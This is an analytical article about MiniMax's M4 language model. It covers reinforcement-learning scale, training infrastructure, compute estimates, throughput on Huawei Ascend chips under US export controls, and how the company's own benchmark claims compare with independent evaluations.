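On DeepSWE v1.1, ProgramBench and AutomationBench, the student came close to the specialists or slightly passed them. Merging the specialists into the student took about 40% of the GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) that merging them with complete attempts would take. The comparison isolates the effect of the schedule fairly well, but 雷峰网 doesn't report how high the student would have scored with complete attempts throughout. Three tests are also too few to show that the merged model kept the abilities from all 28 tracks.

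MiniMax also lowered Muon's momentum from 0.95 to 0.80, which shortened its running average of gradients from roughly 20 steps to five. The average signal moved from about −0.060 to −0.048, so the specialists' probabilities for the student's tokens rose from about 94% of the student's own to about 95%. The student became slightly more like its teachers, though this alone does not show that it solved more tasks.

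### Forge V2.0: keeping the run going

Forge connects the agents, their sandboxes and the chips. The first version, which MiniMax described with M2.5, separates an agent's logic from the training software, so it can train a model inside a finished agent program whether or not MiniMax can inspect the program's workings. According to MiniMax, Forge V2.0 extends RL to models of 3 trillion parameters, contexts of a million tokens and clusters of 10,000 AI chips, up from the 512 used in M1's RL run.

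Failures are routine in a cluster of that size. If each chip fails once every five years on average, one of the 10,000 fails every 4.4 hours. Five or six chips would fail during a 24-hour task like the browser demonstration. A system that stopped whenever a chip failed would spend much of its time restarting.

MiniMax built fault tolerance into the training and inference software, the clusters and the sandboxes, which can number around a million. The company says the failure of a single part no longer interrupts training, even on long tasks and mixed types of chip.

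Throwing away interrupted attempts would keep the run going but distort what the model learns. If an attempt has a 0.5% chance of interruption per hour, the system would lose 0.5% of one-hour attempts but 11% of 24-hour attempts. Training would gradually shift towards short tasks. A system can avoid this by saving each attempt's state, including the files in the sandbox, and resuming the attempt on other hardware.

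Attempts of very different lengths also cause a scheduling problem. If training waits for all of them in order, most chips sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. If it uses whichever attempts finish first, it gets mostly short tasks at the beginning, and the long ones arrive when the model that produced them is out of date. The first version of Forge used a compromise that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* calls windowed FIFO (first in, first out). With a queue of 1,000 attempts and a window of 300, training could take any finished attempt among the oldest 300 but none from further back. This limits the waiting and the age of the attempts, and CISPO's cap reduces the effect of the remaining differences between the old and new models.

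The first version also merged attempts that begin with the same text, so that training processes the shared part only once. For 16 attempts that share their first 50,000 tokens and then continue separately for 10,000 each, merging reduces the number of tokens processed from 960,000 to 210,000.

According to ITBear, Yan said that the platform can run 30 to 40 experiments at once and that RL throughput had increased fivefold. Divided evenly, 10,000 chips would give each experiment between 250 and 330, and MiniMax could train all 28 specialists at the same time. The report gives no baseline for the fivefold increase, which measures the whole system. MiniMax changed the attention mechanism, number format and scheduling as well as Forge, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from any one change.

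### The amount of computation

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. M4 has 66 billion active parameters, so the total for pre-training is about 6 × 66 billion × the number of tokens. No token count has appeared in coverage of M4, so the table uses a range. The upper end is 100 trillion tokens, the size to which MiniMax said it could expand M3's training data.

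| Pre-training tokens | Pre-training operations | With RL at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 trillion | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |

The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add little computation on short texts but more on long ones. MiniMax would have needed about 210 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations in total, so training M4 very probably took fewer operations than that.

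Anthropic has said the same of most of its 2026 Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) attribute the statement to a 4 December post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. 有机大橘子 and backslashN's LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) credit it to an article published the same day by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. backslashN adds that the figure includes RL.

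M4 and many Claude models were therefore all trained with less than 10²⁶ of compute, but this doesn't show which used more. Anthropic said that some of its models used far less than 10²⁶. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" also allows for the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶.

The comparison weakens one explanation for the gap between M4 and the best American models, that training a competitive model takes far more operations than MiniMax can afford. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. But the final training run is only part of a model's cost. Neither figure includes the earlier experiments and failed runs, and a company with more chips can do more of both.

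RL's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in compute or tokens. If the system generates each token once and trains on it once, RL takes about eight operations per active parameter for each token, two to generate it and six to train on it. At 20% of pre-training compute, M4's RL would have covered about 15% as many tokens as pre-training. With 30 trillion tokens in pre-training, that would be 4.5 trillion, or 45 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

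RL would be larger relative to pre-training if measured in chip time, because generating text one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than training does. If generation ran at a fifth of training's efficiency, its two operations would take as long as ten operations in training. RL would then take 40% as much chip time as pre-training, even though it needed only 20% as many operations.

### Whether RL has reached its limit

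MiniMax believes more RL would improve M4 further. Its technical report describes no sign of saturation yet, according to 有机大橘子, and the company plans to raise RL's share from 20% to 50% in the next version. With the same amount of pre-training, RL compute would grow 2.5-fold if the 50% is also measured against pre-training, or fivefold, equaling pre-training, if it means half of all training compute.

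The best evidence for the claim would be a curve of scores on unseen tasks against the amount of RL, with the pre-trained model, tasks and algorithm held constant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pre-training loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before RL and can forecast its strength at that point. Because this loss doesn't depend on RL, comparing models with the same loss but different amounts of RL could help to separate the effects of pre-training and RL.

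The experiments that 雷峰网 describes don't show what another month of RL would add. The DeepSWE result concerns the length of attempts, and the 40% figure concerns the cost of merging. MiniMax's older models provide some indirect evidence that more RL helps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that M2.7 scored 66.6 on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of machine-learning tasks, while M2.5, which has the same architecture, scored 51.5. But MiniMax changed more than the amount of RL between those two models.

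More RL would plausibly have improved M4 further. MiniMax had only about two months between the end of pre-training and the launch, and MSynth can keep supplying harder tasks. But each further improvement can require more compute. If every doubling of RL adds three points to a score, a 2.5-fold increase adds about four points and a fivefold increase about seven. MiniMax would have to weigh those points against using the same chips to pre-train a better base model.

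## Throughput on Huawei and T-Head chips under export controls

US export controls limit how many advanced chips MiniMax can get, so the amount of reinforcement learning it can do depends heavily on each chip's throughput. The company's main evidence that M4's design raises throughput is a speed test on Huawei's Ascend 950DT.

### What US rules keep from Chinese buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance:

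TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a US licence for export to China. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 60,000. Huawei has announced 2,000 trillion for its 950DT, which gives a TPP of 8,000, so that chip would also need a licence if an American company made it. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's older H200, which is far below the GB300.

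Separate controls from December 2024 cover HBM, including memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea with American technology.

For several years Chinese companies had a legal way round the chip limits. As TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains, a company that could not buy a restricted processor could still rent time on one in another country. BIS restricted this on 19 November 2026, two weeks before MiniMax announced M4. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three main changes:

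- Advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there.
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand join the places for which advanced chips need a licence, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt.
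- Chip factories, and companies that assemble and test chips, have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls below the limits if its designer lacks BIS approval. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to use the best foreign factories.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as a large increase in scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access for existing customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of that research firm's findings.

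SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about 750,000 chips if each uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. The controls have made Nvidia chips scarcer in China but have not kept them out.

### Why HBM is the tightest constraint

Huawei can get logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the calculations, from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. It has much more trouble getting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI, a research group that modelled Huawei's production. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced very little HBM at the start of 2026, and Huawei had been relying on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile during 2026.

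The group estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, divided like this:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of the total are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for prefill. The 950PR has the same processor as the 950DT but reads its memory at only 1.6 terabytes per second. Memory speed matters less in prefill than in decode, so Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT. An HBM shortage therefore mainly limits decode capacity, which MiniMax needs both to serve M4 to customers and to generate attempts for RL.

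Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, each much faster than Huawei's. Huawei's total output will have less than 4% of the theoretical computing power of Nvidia's. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, that share could stay at around 1% until 2028. The gap in usable HBM is even wider, with Nvidia having 73 times as much as Huawei in 2026. Epoch AI expects that to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

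These are model estimates, and the mix of chips is the least certain part. The total of 1.5 million is more reliable because it matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites.

### The Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890

Huawei announced the 950DT in 2025 for release in the fourth quarter of 2026, with the specifications listed in Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The version Huawei now offers in its Atlas 650E, an eight-chip server, is weaker. The table compares both versions with one of the processors in Nvidia's GB300. The Atlas version's computing figures are the server's totals divided by eight.

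| Per chip | 950DT as announced | 950DT in the Atlas 650E | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 144 GB | 96 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | Up to 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 1.56 quadrillion | 15 quadrillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1 quadrillion | 0.80 quadrillion | 5 quadrillion |
| Links to other chips | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s, with two servers joined | 1.8 TB/s |

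Most 950DTs are probably the 96-gigabyte version. Epoch AI expects three-quarters of the 950DTs in 2026, or 240,000 chips, to use Chinese HBM, and it assumes those chips have 96 gigabytes.

A 4-bit copy of M4's weights would take up an estimated 1.54 terabytes. Two Atlas servers have 16 chips with a total of 1.536 terabytes of memory, about the same as the weights alone, so they would have no room for users' caches. Sixteen chips with 144 gigabytes each would have about 760 gigabytes left over.

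Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 processors so that they work as one machine, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of the older 910C chips. The newer 950DT can be connected in groups of up to 8,192 chips, according to *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor* (Peddie). Large groups suit a model with many experts. If M4 exchanges about as much data per token as M3, a chip that produces 1,589 tokens per second moves roughly 9 gigabytes per second between experts, about 1% of what even a single Atlas server's links can carry. The delay in each exchange is more likely to be a problem, because at 100 tokens per second M4 has only about 0.15 milliseconds for each of its 68 layers.

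Much less is public about M4 on T-Head's Zhenwu M890. MiniMax says M4 makes full use of the M890 "SuperNode", another group of closely linked chips, but gives no memory size, bandwidth or throughput. 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial daily, adds only that MiniMax has deployed and optimised M4 there for inference. No published measurement supports the claim about T-Head's chip, and the Huawei result can't substitute for one.

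### What MiniMax measured

With each user receiving 100 tokens per second, M4 produced 1,589 tokens per second on each 950DT. One chip therefore served about 16 users. MiniMax describes this as three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on Nvidia's GB300, so Kimi's figure must be about 530 tokens per second, or five users per chip. (Some Chinese reports use a phrase that can also mean four times as much, but the English announcement gives 3×.)

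MiniMax's threefold lead applies to one speed per user. An operator can raise a chip's total output by serving more people at once, but each of them then waits longer for every token. Suppose a pass through the model takes 6 milliseconds plus 0.25 milliseconds for each user. With 16 users it takes 10 milliseconds, so each gets 100 tokens per second and the chip produces 1,600. With 64 users it takes 22 milliseconds, so each gets about 45 tokens per second and the chip produces about 2,900. This tradeoff differs for every combination of model and chip, so at 30 tokens per second per user the lead could be larger or smaller, or the GB300 could be ahead.

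The result also implies a minimum number of chips. If each pass produces one token per user, it has to finish in 10 milliseconds, during which a 950DT can read 4 TB/s × 0.01 s = 40 gigabytes. M4's weights are 1,370 gigabytes at 4 bits, and with hundreds of users nearly every expert is in use. Reading all the weights in time takes at least 35 chips, which together would serve about 560 users. If M4 predicts several tokens ahead and gets two from each pass, 18 chips could be enough. MiniMax has not published the number of chips or the batch size.

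The text of its announcement also doesn't give the context length or the number format, and both could change the meaning of the result. At 10,000 tokens of context, 16 users' caches take up less than 3 gigabytes and fit easily in HBM. The test would then measure M4's compact design and barely involve MFlashKV, the system that moves the cache to drives. At a million tokens, the 16 caches take up 278 gigabytes, which no 950DT can hold, and 1,589 tokens per second would be a much more impressive result. MiniMax's separate test of MFlashKV can't fill in the missing details. Its median of 14.2 milliseconds per token is about 70 tokens per second for each user, so the conditions were different.

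DeepSeek gave more context when it published its own software for Ascend chips on 1 December. In live operation, the average input was about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and a single stream ran at 138 tokens per second, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. These figures don't include throughput per chip, so they can't be compared directly with M4's, but they do indicate what kind of work the chips were doing.

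### Taking the GB300 comparison apart

MiniMax measured M4 itself and took Kimi's figure from SemiAnalysis, so the model, the chip, the software and the tester all differ. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 points out in *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026) that the comparison is not a test of M4 on two chips. 钛媒体 warns against concluding that Chinese chips have overtaken foreign ones under equal conditions.

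The threefold lead also depends on which rival M4 is compared with. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports the same 1,589 tokens per second as equal to rival models on the GB300. 自由時報 reports that M4 did better than some smaller open models on the GB300. All three descriptions are probably correct, and MiniMax probably compared M4 with several models, of which Kimi K3.1 was one of the slower. If so, the threefold figure is a lead over one competitor and is weak evidence about the GB300 in general.

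Kimi K3.1 is a reasonable match for M4 in size. 雷峰网 describes the model run on the GB300, without naming it, as belonging to the 2.8-trillion-parameter class, close to M4's 2.74 trillion. But MiniMax's announcement doesn't give the number of parameters Kimi uses per token, so it's unclear whether M4's lead comes partly from doing less computation per token or was achieved despite doing more.

MiniMax and SemiAnalysis may also have counted different chips. 科创板日报 describes the 1,589 tokens as decode throughput per chip. Large services often run prefill and decode on separate chips, and a tester can divide the output by the number of decode chips or by the total number of chips. If 16 decode chips each produced 1,600 tokens per second and eight more chips handled prefill, the first method would give 1,600 per chip and the second 1,067. A good part of the gap could come from this difference if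 MiniMax used one method and SemiAnalysis the other.

SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks* reports results both for agent work, with many turns and long contexts, and for inputs and outputs of fixed length. A chip can score very differently on the two. MiniMax names SemiAnalysis as its source for Kimi but does not specify the test in the text of its announcement.

### 13% or 20% of the GB300's computation

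MiniMax says the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's compute, while 雷峰网 gives about 20%. Both are right, for different number formats:

4-bit: 2 ÷ 15 = 13%

8-bit: 1 ÷ 5 = 20%

雷峰网 labels its figure as 8-bit. MiniMax doesn't name a format, but its number matches the 4-bit specifications exactly. Nvidia designed the GB300 to be especially fast at 4 bits. It runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Huawei's 950DT runs only twice as fast. Epoch AI uses a lower 4-bit figure of 13.5 quadrillion operations per second for the B300, the processor inside the GB300, which would make the 950DT 15% as fast.

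MiniMax says the 950DT has half the GB300's HBM. This is true of the 144-gigabyte version, but the 96-gigabyte version has a third, and its 4-bit share of computation is also lower, at about 10%. MiniMax may have tested the larger version, or tested the smaller one and quoted the announced specifications, in which case its result is better than it claims.

Computation hardly limits decode, so the 13% makes the result sound more surprising than it is. Excluding attention, M4 needs about 132 billion operations per token, or 0.21 quadrillion per second at 1,589 tokens per second. That is about a tenth of the 950DT's announced 4-bit peak. If Kimi needs as many operations per token as M4, the GB300 was using less than 0.5% of its peak. Most of the GB300's extra computing power was idle in this test but would have been useful in prefill or training.

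Memory bandwidth is a fairer measure of the 950DT's disadvantage, and the chip has half as much as the GB300. M4 on the 950DT produced about 400 tokens per second for each terabyte per second of bandwidth, compared with about 66 for Kimi on the GB300. Nothing in the 950DT's specifications would make it use bandwidth six times as well, so the gap probably comes from the model, its software and whatever differed in the test conditions.

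### A test that would separate the model from the chip

MiniMax's comparison fills two of the four cells in this table, which gives tokens per second per chip at 100 per user:

| | Ascend 950DT | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| M4 | 1,589 | Not published |
| Kimi K3.1 | Not published | About 530 |

Running M4 on the GB300 would be enough to divide the threefold lead into two parts:

(M4 on 950DT ÷ Kimi on GB300) = (M4 on 950DT ÷ M4 on GB300) × (M4 on GB300 ÷ Kimi on GB300)

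The first factor on the right is the chip's contribution and the second is the model's. If throughput were proportional to memory bandwidth, M4 would produce about 3,180 tokens per second on a GB300, making the chip's factor 0.5 and the model's 6. If M4 reached only 1,600 on the GB300, the factors would be 1 and 3, and Huawei's chip would account for much more of the result. Also testing Kimi on the 950DT would show whether M4 is especially efficient on Huawei's hardware or equally efficient on other chips.

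A fair comparison would require one tester to run all four combinations with the same context lengths, number format and method of counting chips, and to publish the full curve of speed against throughput. Each combination would also need properly tuned software. Yan Junjie said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, according to Chi and Xu. He did not define the measure, but if it refers to throughput per chip, M4 started at about 29 tokens per second on the same hardware. A test of M4 on Nvidia chips without such tuning could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

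SemiAnalysis could run the Nvidia half of this test once MiniMax releases the weights. It already tests M3.1 Flash with public, reproducible runs. MiniMax may be able to do it sooner because MFlashKV already supports Nvidia's chips.

### Which chips trained M4

MiniMax's own figures show that M4 runs well on Chinese chips, but the company has not said whether it also trained the model entirely on them. Its announcement mentions "multiple chip platforms" in connection with pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, without matching any chip to a stage. It names the 950DT and the M890 only in the passage on inference hardware, and 科创板日报 also describes them as chips for deployment.

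950DTs are very unlikely to have done most of M4's pre-training, because it ended around the beginning of October and Huawei scheduled the chip for the fourth quarter. Epoch AI thinks mass production probably started in the second half of the year. Early samples could have helped near the end, but a run of this size needs thousands of chips for weeks or months.

That leaves Nvidia's chips, older Ascends, T-Head's chips or a mixture. Nvidia is the most likely source of a large share. MiniMax trained M1 on Nvidia's H800s and tested M3's attention mechanism on the same chip. Renting restricted chips abroad was also still possible when M4's pre-training ended, six weeks before the new rule. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show that MiniMax rented such chips for M4.

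The evidence that MiniMax used Chinese chips is stronger for reinforcement learning (RL), which ran in October and November. MiniMax says the 950DT's throughput advantage lets it expand RL cheaply, which makes sense only if those chips generate the attempts that RL learns from, or soon will. 自由時報 reports that MiniMax trained the 28 specialists at the same time on multiple clusters. This suits a company with several incompatible groups of chips, because one specialist could train on Nvidia hardware while another used Huawei's. M4's RL also uses 4-bit numbers, which the 950DT can calculate with directly. The H800 can store weights in that form but can't calculate with them directly.

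Other Chinese developers have been much more explicit about the chips they used. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and showed the training system live for three days in November, Chi and Xu report. Meituan, a delivery company, completed the full training of LongCat-2.0 in June on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Training on Chinese chips is good publicity in China, so MiniMax would have had good reason to announce it for a model ten times the size of China Telecom's. Its silence suggests that it used foreign chips for at least some of the training, though a company might also keep quiet about its suppliers for legal or commercial reasons.

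### Does M4 show that the controls have failed?

Some Chinese commentators see M4 as proof that better software can make up for restricted hardware. People in the industry quoted by 中国宁波网 say that running large models efficiently on Chinese chips reduces the need for imported ones and gives Chinese chipmakers more time to develop. 快科技 credits M4's optimisation with making the Ascend 950 competitive with the GB300. There is a good argument for this view, because the controls work largely by making HBM scarce and M4 needs less HBM for each user. At MiniMax's event, Huawei inference specialist Hu Ting said the company had also contributed a plug-in system to vLLM, a widely used open program for running language models, so that new models can run on Ascend chips without a long adaptation.

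MiniMax's founder, Yan, supports the opposite reading. According to Chi and Xu, he gave M4 a mark of only 50 because limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. M4's savings are also limited, because drives can hold most of the cache but not the weights, which alone take up the HBM of at least 15 of the 96-gigabyte chips. Better software also helps companies that have enough chips. MFlashKV is free for anyone to use, and an American company with GB300s could adopt the same kind of attention and gain at least as much.

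Production figures allow a rough estimate of both effects. If one 950DT running M4 does the work of three GB300s running Kimi, the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would match 960,000 GB300s, or 16% of Nvidia's output for the year. That is much higher than 4%, although the two percentages measure different things. But the 16% figure assumes that Nvidia's customers keep using a less efficient model. If they ran M4 too, and each GB300 did twice the work of a 950DT because of its higher bandwidth, the 320,000 950DTs would match only 160,000 GB300s, or less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

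M4 is therefore good evidence that MiniMax can serve a very large model on Huawei's chips, but it does little to show that export controls no longer matter. The controls will probably matter more for its successor. MiniMax wants to raise RL's share from 20% to 50%, and if it does rent restricted Nvidia chips abroad, the operator will need a licence from February under the new rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running inference overseas. MiniMax would then be pre-training on Chinese chips, and it has published no measurements of pre-training on them.

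## Benchmark scores: MiniMax's own tests and independent ones

MiniMax and outside testers roughly agree that M4 is among the best Chinese models and clearly behind the best American ones, but their results give different impressions of its lead over Chinese rivals. According to PyTorchKR, M4 comes first among open models on 27 of the 30 benchmarks in MiniMax's table, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes first on the other three. On the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests, M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score 47 points.

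Both results can be correct. If M4 led by one point on 27 tests and trailed by nine points on three, the two models would have the same average. The results also depend on the choice of tests. MiniMax selected its 30, and Artificial Analysis selected the other nine.

### What the main tests involve

In most of these tests the model works in a real computer environment, and a program checks the result.

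- In Terminal-Bench, the model carries out tasks by typing commands, for example to repair a misconfigured server. Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same idea to scientific computing.
- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is a programming test in which the model works on a whole code repository instead of a single file.
- DeepSWE consists of 113 real feature requests from open-source projects in five programming languages, according to *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE*, a page on one outside run of the test. A solution counts only if it passes hidden tests of the new feature and breaks none of the project's existing tests.
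- In OSWorld, the model operates a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.
- In PostTrainBench, the model has to train other, smaller models. The original version gave it ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and scored it on how well the smaller models then did in mathematics, coding and other subjects.
- AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. In its original scoring, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines the other 15 scores 35. If it guesses those 15 and gets only three right, its score falls to 26.
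- HLE-Diamond contains very difficult exam questions by subject experts, and CritPt contains research problems in physics.

The three remaining tests in the Intelligence Index are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis also uses them in its indexes for finance and for strategy and operations, so they mainly test office work.

All-or-nothing grading makes scores on long tasks very sensitive to small errors. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake fails it, a model that gets each step right 82% of the time finishes about 2% of such tasks, while a model with 97% accuracy per step finishes about 54%. This is only a rough model, because real agents can notice and correct mistakes, but it explains how a score can jump from almost nothing to more than half in one generation.

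### MiniMax's table of 30

MiniMax claims the lead among Chinese and open models in areas including "RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems. One benchmark in this area is PostTrainBench, which measures how well a model trains other models. *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (Paul, 2026) reports that M4 scored 38.2 on version 1.2, which the company describes as approaching the level of the best closed models. Paul mentions the score alongside the low cost of M4's own reinforcement learning, which the benchmark does not measure.

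MiniMax's figures show M4's distance from the American frontier most clearly in coding. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, M4 scored 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, M4 scored 44.0 and a commercial rival, apparently Fable again, scored 73.3. The 29-point gap on SWE-Marathon is more awkward for MiniMax because it promotes M4 for this kind of work, for example with its 24-hour browser demonstration.

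Three parts of the table compare results from unequal conditions, as PyTorchKR points out.

On Code Arena, which ranks models on coding, M4's score comes from an automatic evaluation called AutoEval, while its rivals' scores come from people's votes. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, Fable 5.2 was scored on a different set of tasks from M4, so the table can't show how far apart the two models are.

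MiniMax used its own M3.1 Flash to grade two finance tests. This could raise M4's scores relative to other models' scores, because models often give higher scores to text that resembles their own, and M3.1 Flash and M4 come from the same company and probably share some training data. MiniMax could check for this by having people, or another company's model, regrade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

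The 27 first places also depend on which rivals the table includes. Paul names Kimi K3.1, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 among the open models that M4 beats on MiniMax's benchmarks. Artificial Analysis has tested GLM-5.4, a newer version that beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierCode-AA 2.0. If MiniMax's table includes GLM 5.3 but not GLM-5.4, M4 might lose a few of its first places if the newer model were added.

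A developer can also make such a count look better by choosing which tests to report. One that ran 40 tests and led on 27 could leave out ten of the others and report 27 out of 30. There is no evidence that MiniMax did this, but readers of the table can't rule it out. Press reports don't help, because outlets such as 钛媒体 repeat the figure of 27 without having run the tests.

### Artificial Analysis's results

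Artificial Analysis published its evaluation of M4 on 5 December, two days after the launch. The table shows the results reported in IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). A dash means the article gives no figure.

| Test | M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.4 | Qwen4 Max | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 47 | 47 | – | – | 19 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | 68% | – | – | 2% |
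| Terminal-Bench-Science | 43% | – | – | – | Under 1% |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33% | 25% | 28% | 26% | – |

M4 scored 28 points higher than M3 on the index, and the two terminal tests account for only part of that gain. If all nine tests counted equally, those two would contribute about 11 points, and the other seven would have to improve by an average of about 22 points each to supply the remaining 17. M4 therefore seems to be better than M3 across most of what the index covers.

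M4 and Kimi tie overall, but M4 is eight points ahead on repository-level programming and 12 points behind on command-line work. With equal weights, these differences nearly cancel out, and rounding could account for the rest. Kimi is probably the better first choice for a company that wants an agent to administer servers, while one that wants changes to a large program has some reason to prefer M4.

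M4's five-point lead over GLM-5.4 on FrontierCode is less certain. On a test with 113 tasks, the size of DeepSWE, a score of 33% has a margin of error of about nine points either way from chance alone. A larger test would have a smaller margin. Chance is much less likely to explain Fable 5.2's lead of almost 16 points over M4.

### 12th or 41st

有机大橘子 ranks M4 12th on the Intelligence Index, behind 11 closed models, while Artificial Analysis's own page ranks it 41st out of 99. Both use the same score of 47, so the difference must come from what they count.

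Artificial Analysis ranks each model within a class. It compares open models only with other open models of similar size, and closed models with all models in the same price range. M4 counts as closed until MiniMax publishes its weights. To find the price range, Artificial Analysis mixes three parts input with one part output:

(3 × $0.80 + $3.10) / 4 = $1.38 per million tokens

This puts M4 in the class above $1, where the median score is 43.

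Price classes alone can't explain the lower rank, because if only 11 models in the world scored higher than M4, no part of the list could contain 40 that did. The longer list probably counts different versions and settings of one model as separate entries. Artificial Analysis has 777 entries in its database, and IT之家 says Kimi's 47 is for its highest reasoning setting. If each of the 11 closed models appeared three or four times, at different levels of reasoning effort, they would fill the 40 places above M4.

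The rank of 12th is therefore the better guide to how many distinct models are ahead of M4, while the rank of 41st is more useful to a customer choosing among every available setting in that price range. M4's rank could also change without any change in the model, because Artificial Analysis should move it to the class of open models with more than 150 billion parameters once MiniMax publishes the weights. On current scores, M4 would share first place in that class with Kimi.

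### Arena's votes

有机大橘子 also reports that M4 ranks first among open models on Arena's agent and code leaderboards. Arena's best-known method is to show a user the work of two unnamed models and ask which is better. It converts the votes into ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is A's rating minus B's. When D is 50, people should prefer A about 57% of the time, and when D is 100, about 64%. A model can therefore rank first even if people prefer it to the second-place model only slightly more than half the time.

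Votes and graded tasks can favor different models. Suppose one model builds a restaurant website that has a beautiful animated menu but loses every tenth booking, and another builds a plain site that never loses one. A voter who looks at both for two minutes will probably prefer the first, while a program that makes 100 test bookings will fail it. Votes are better evidence of whether a page looks good or does what the user had in mind, because no program can easily measure those qualities.

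This difference fits what people have noticed about M4. 快科技's *开源AI第一 新版MiniMax M4.1已在路上* (2026) describes M4 as strong enough to compete with Claude Opus 5.5 on the front end, the part of a program that users see, but weaker on the back end, where a program stores data and applies its rules. Voters favour a model that is stronger on the front end. The FrontierCode result is a partial exception, since M4 beat three Chinese rivals there and nobody judged its work by eye.

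It is also unclear whether M4's position on the code leaderboard came from votes, because the Code Arena score in MiniMax's table came from AutoEval. If AutoEval's rating for M4 was 40 points too high, M4 would appear level with a rival even though people preferred M4 only 44% of the time. Votes also take time to accumulate, and M4 had been public for only three days when 有机大橘子 reported its rank. Even after 1,000 comparisons with evenly matched opponents, a model's rating has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

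### Comparing the evidence ability by ability

| Ability | MiniMax's evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programming in large repositories | First among open models on FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Artificial Analysis reports the same score, ahead of three Chinese rivals |
| Command-line work | Behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Artificial Analysis also puts Kimi ahead |
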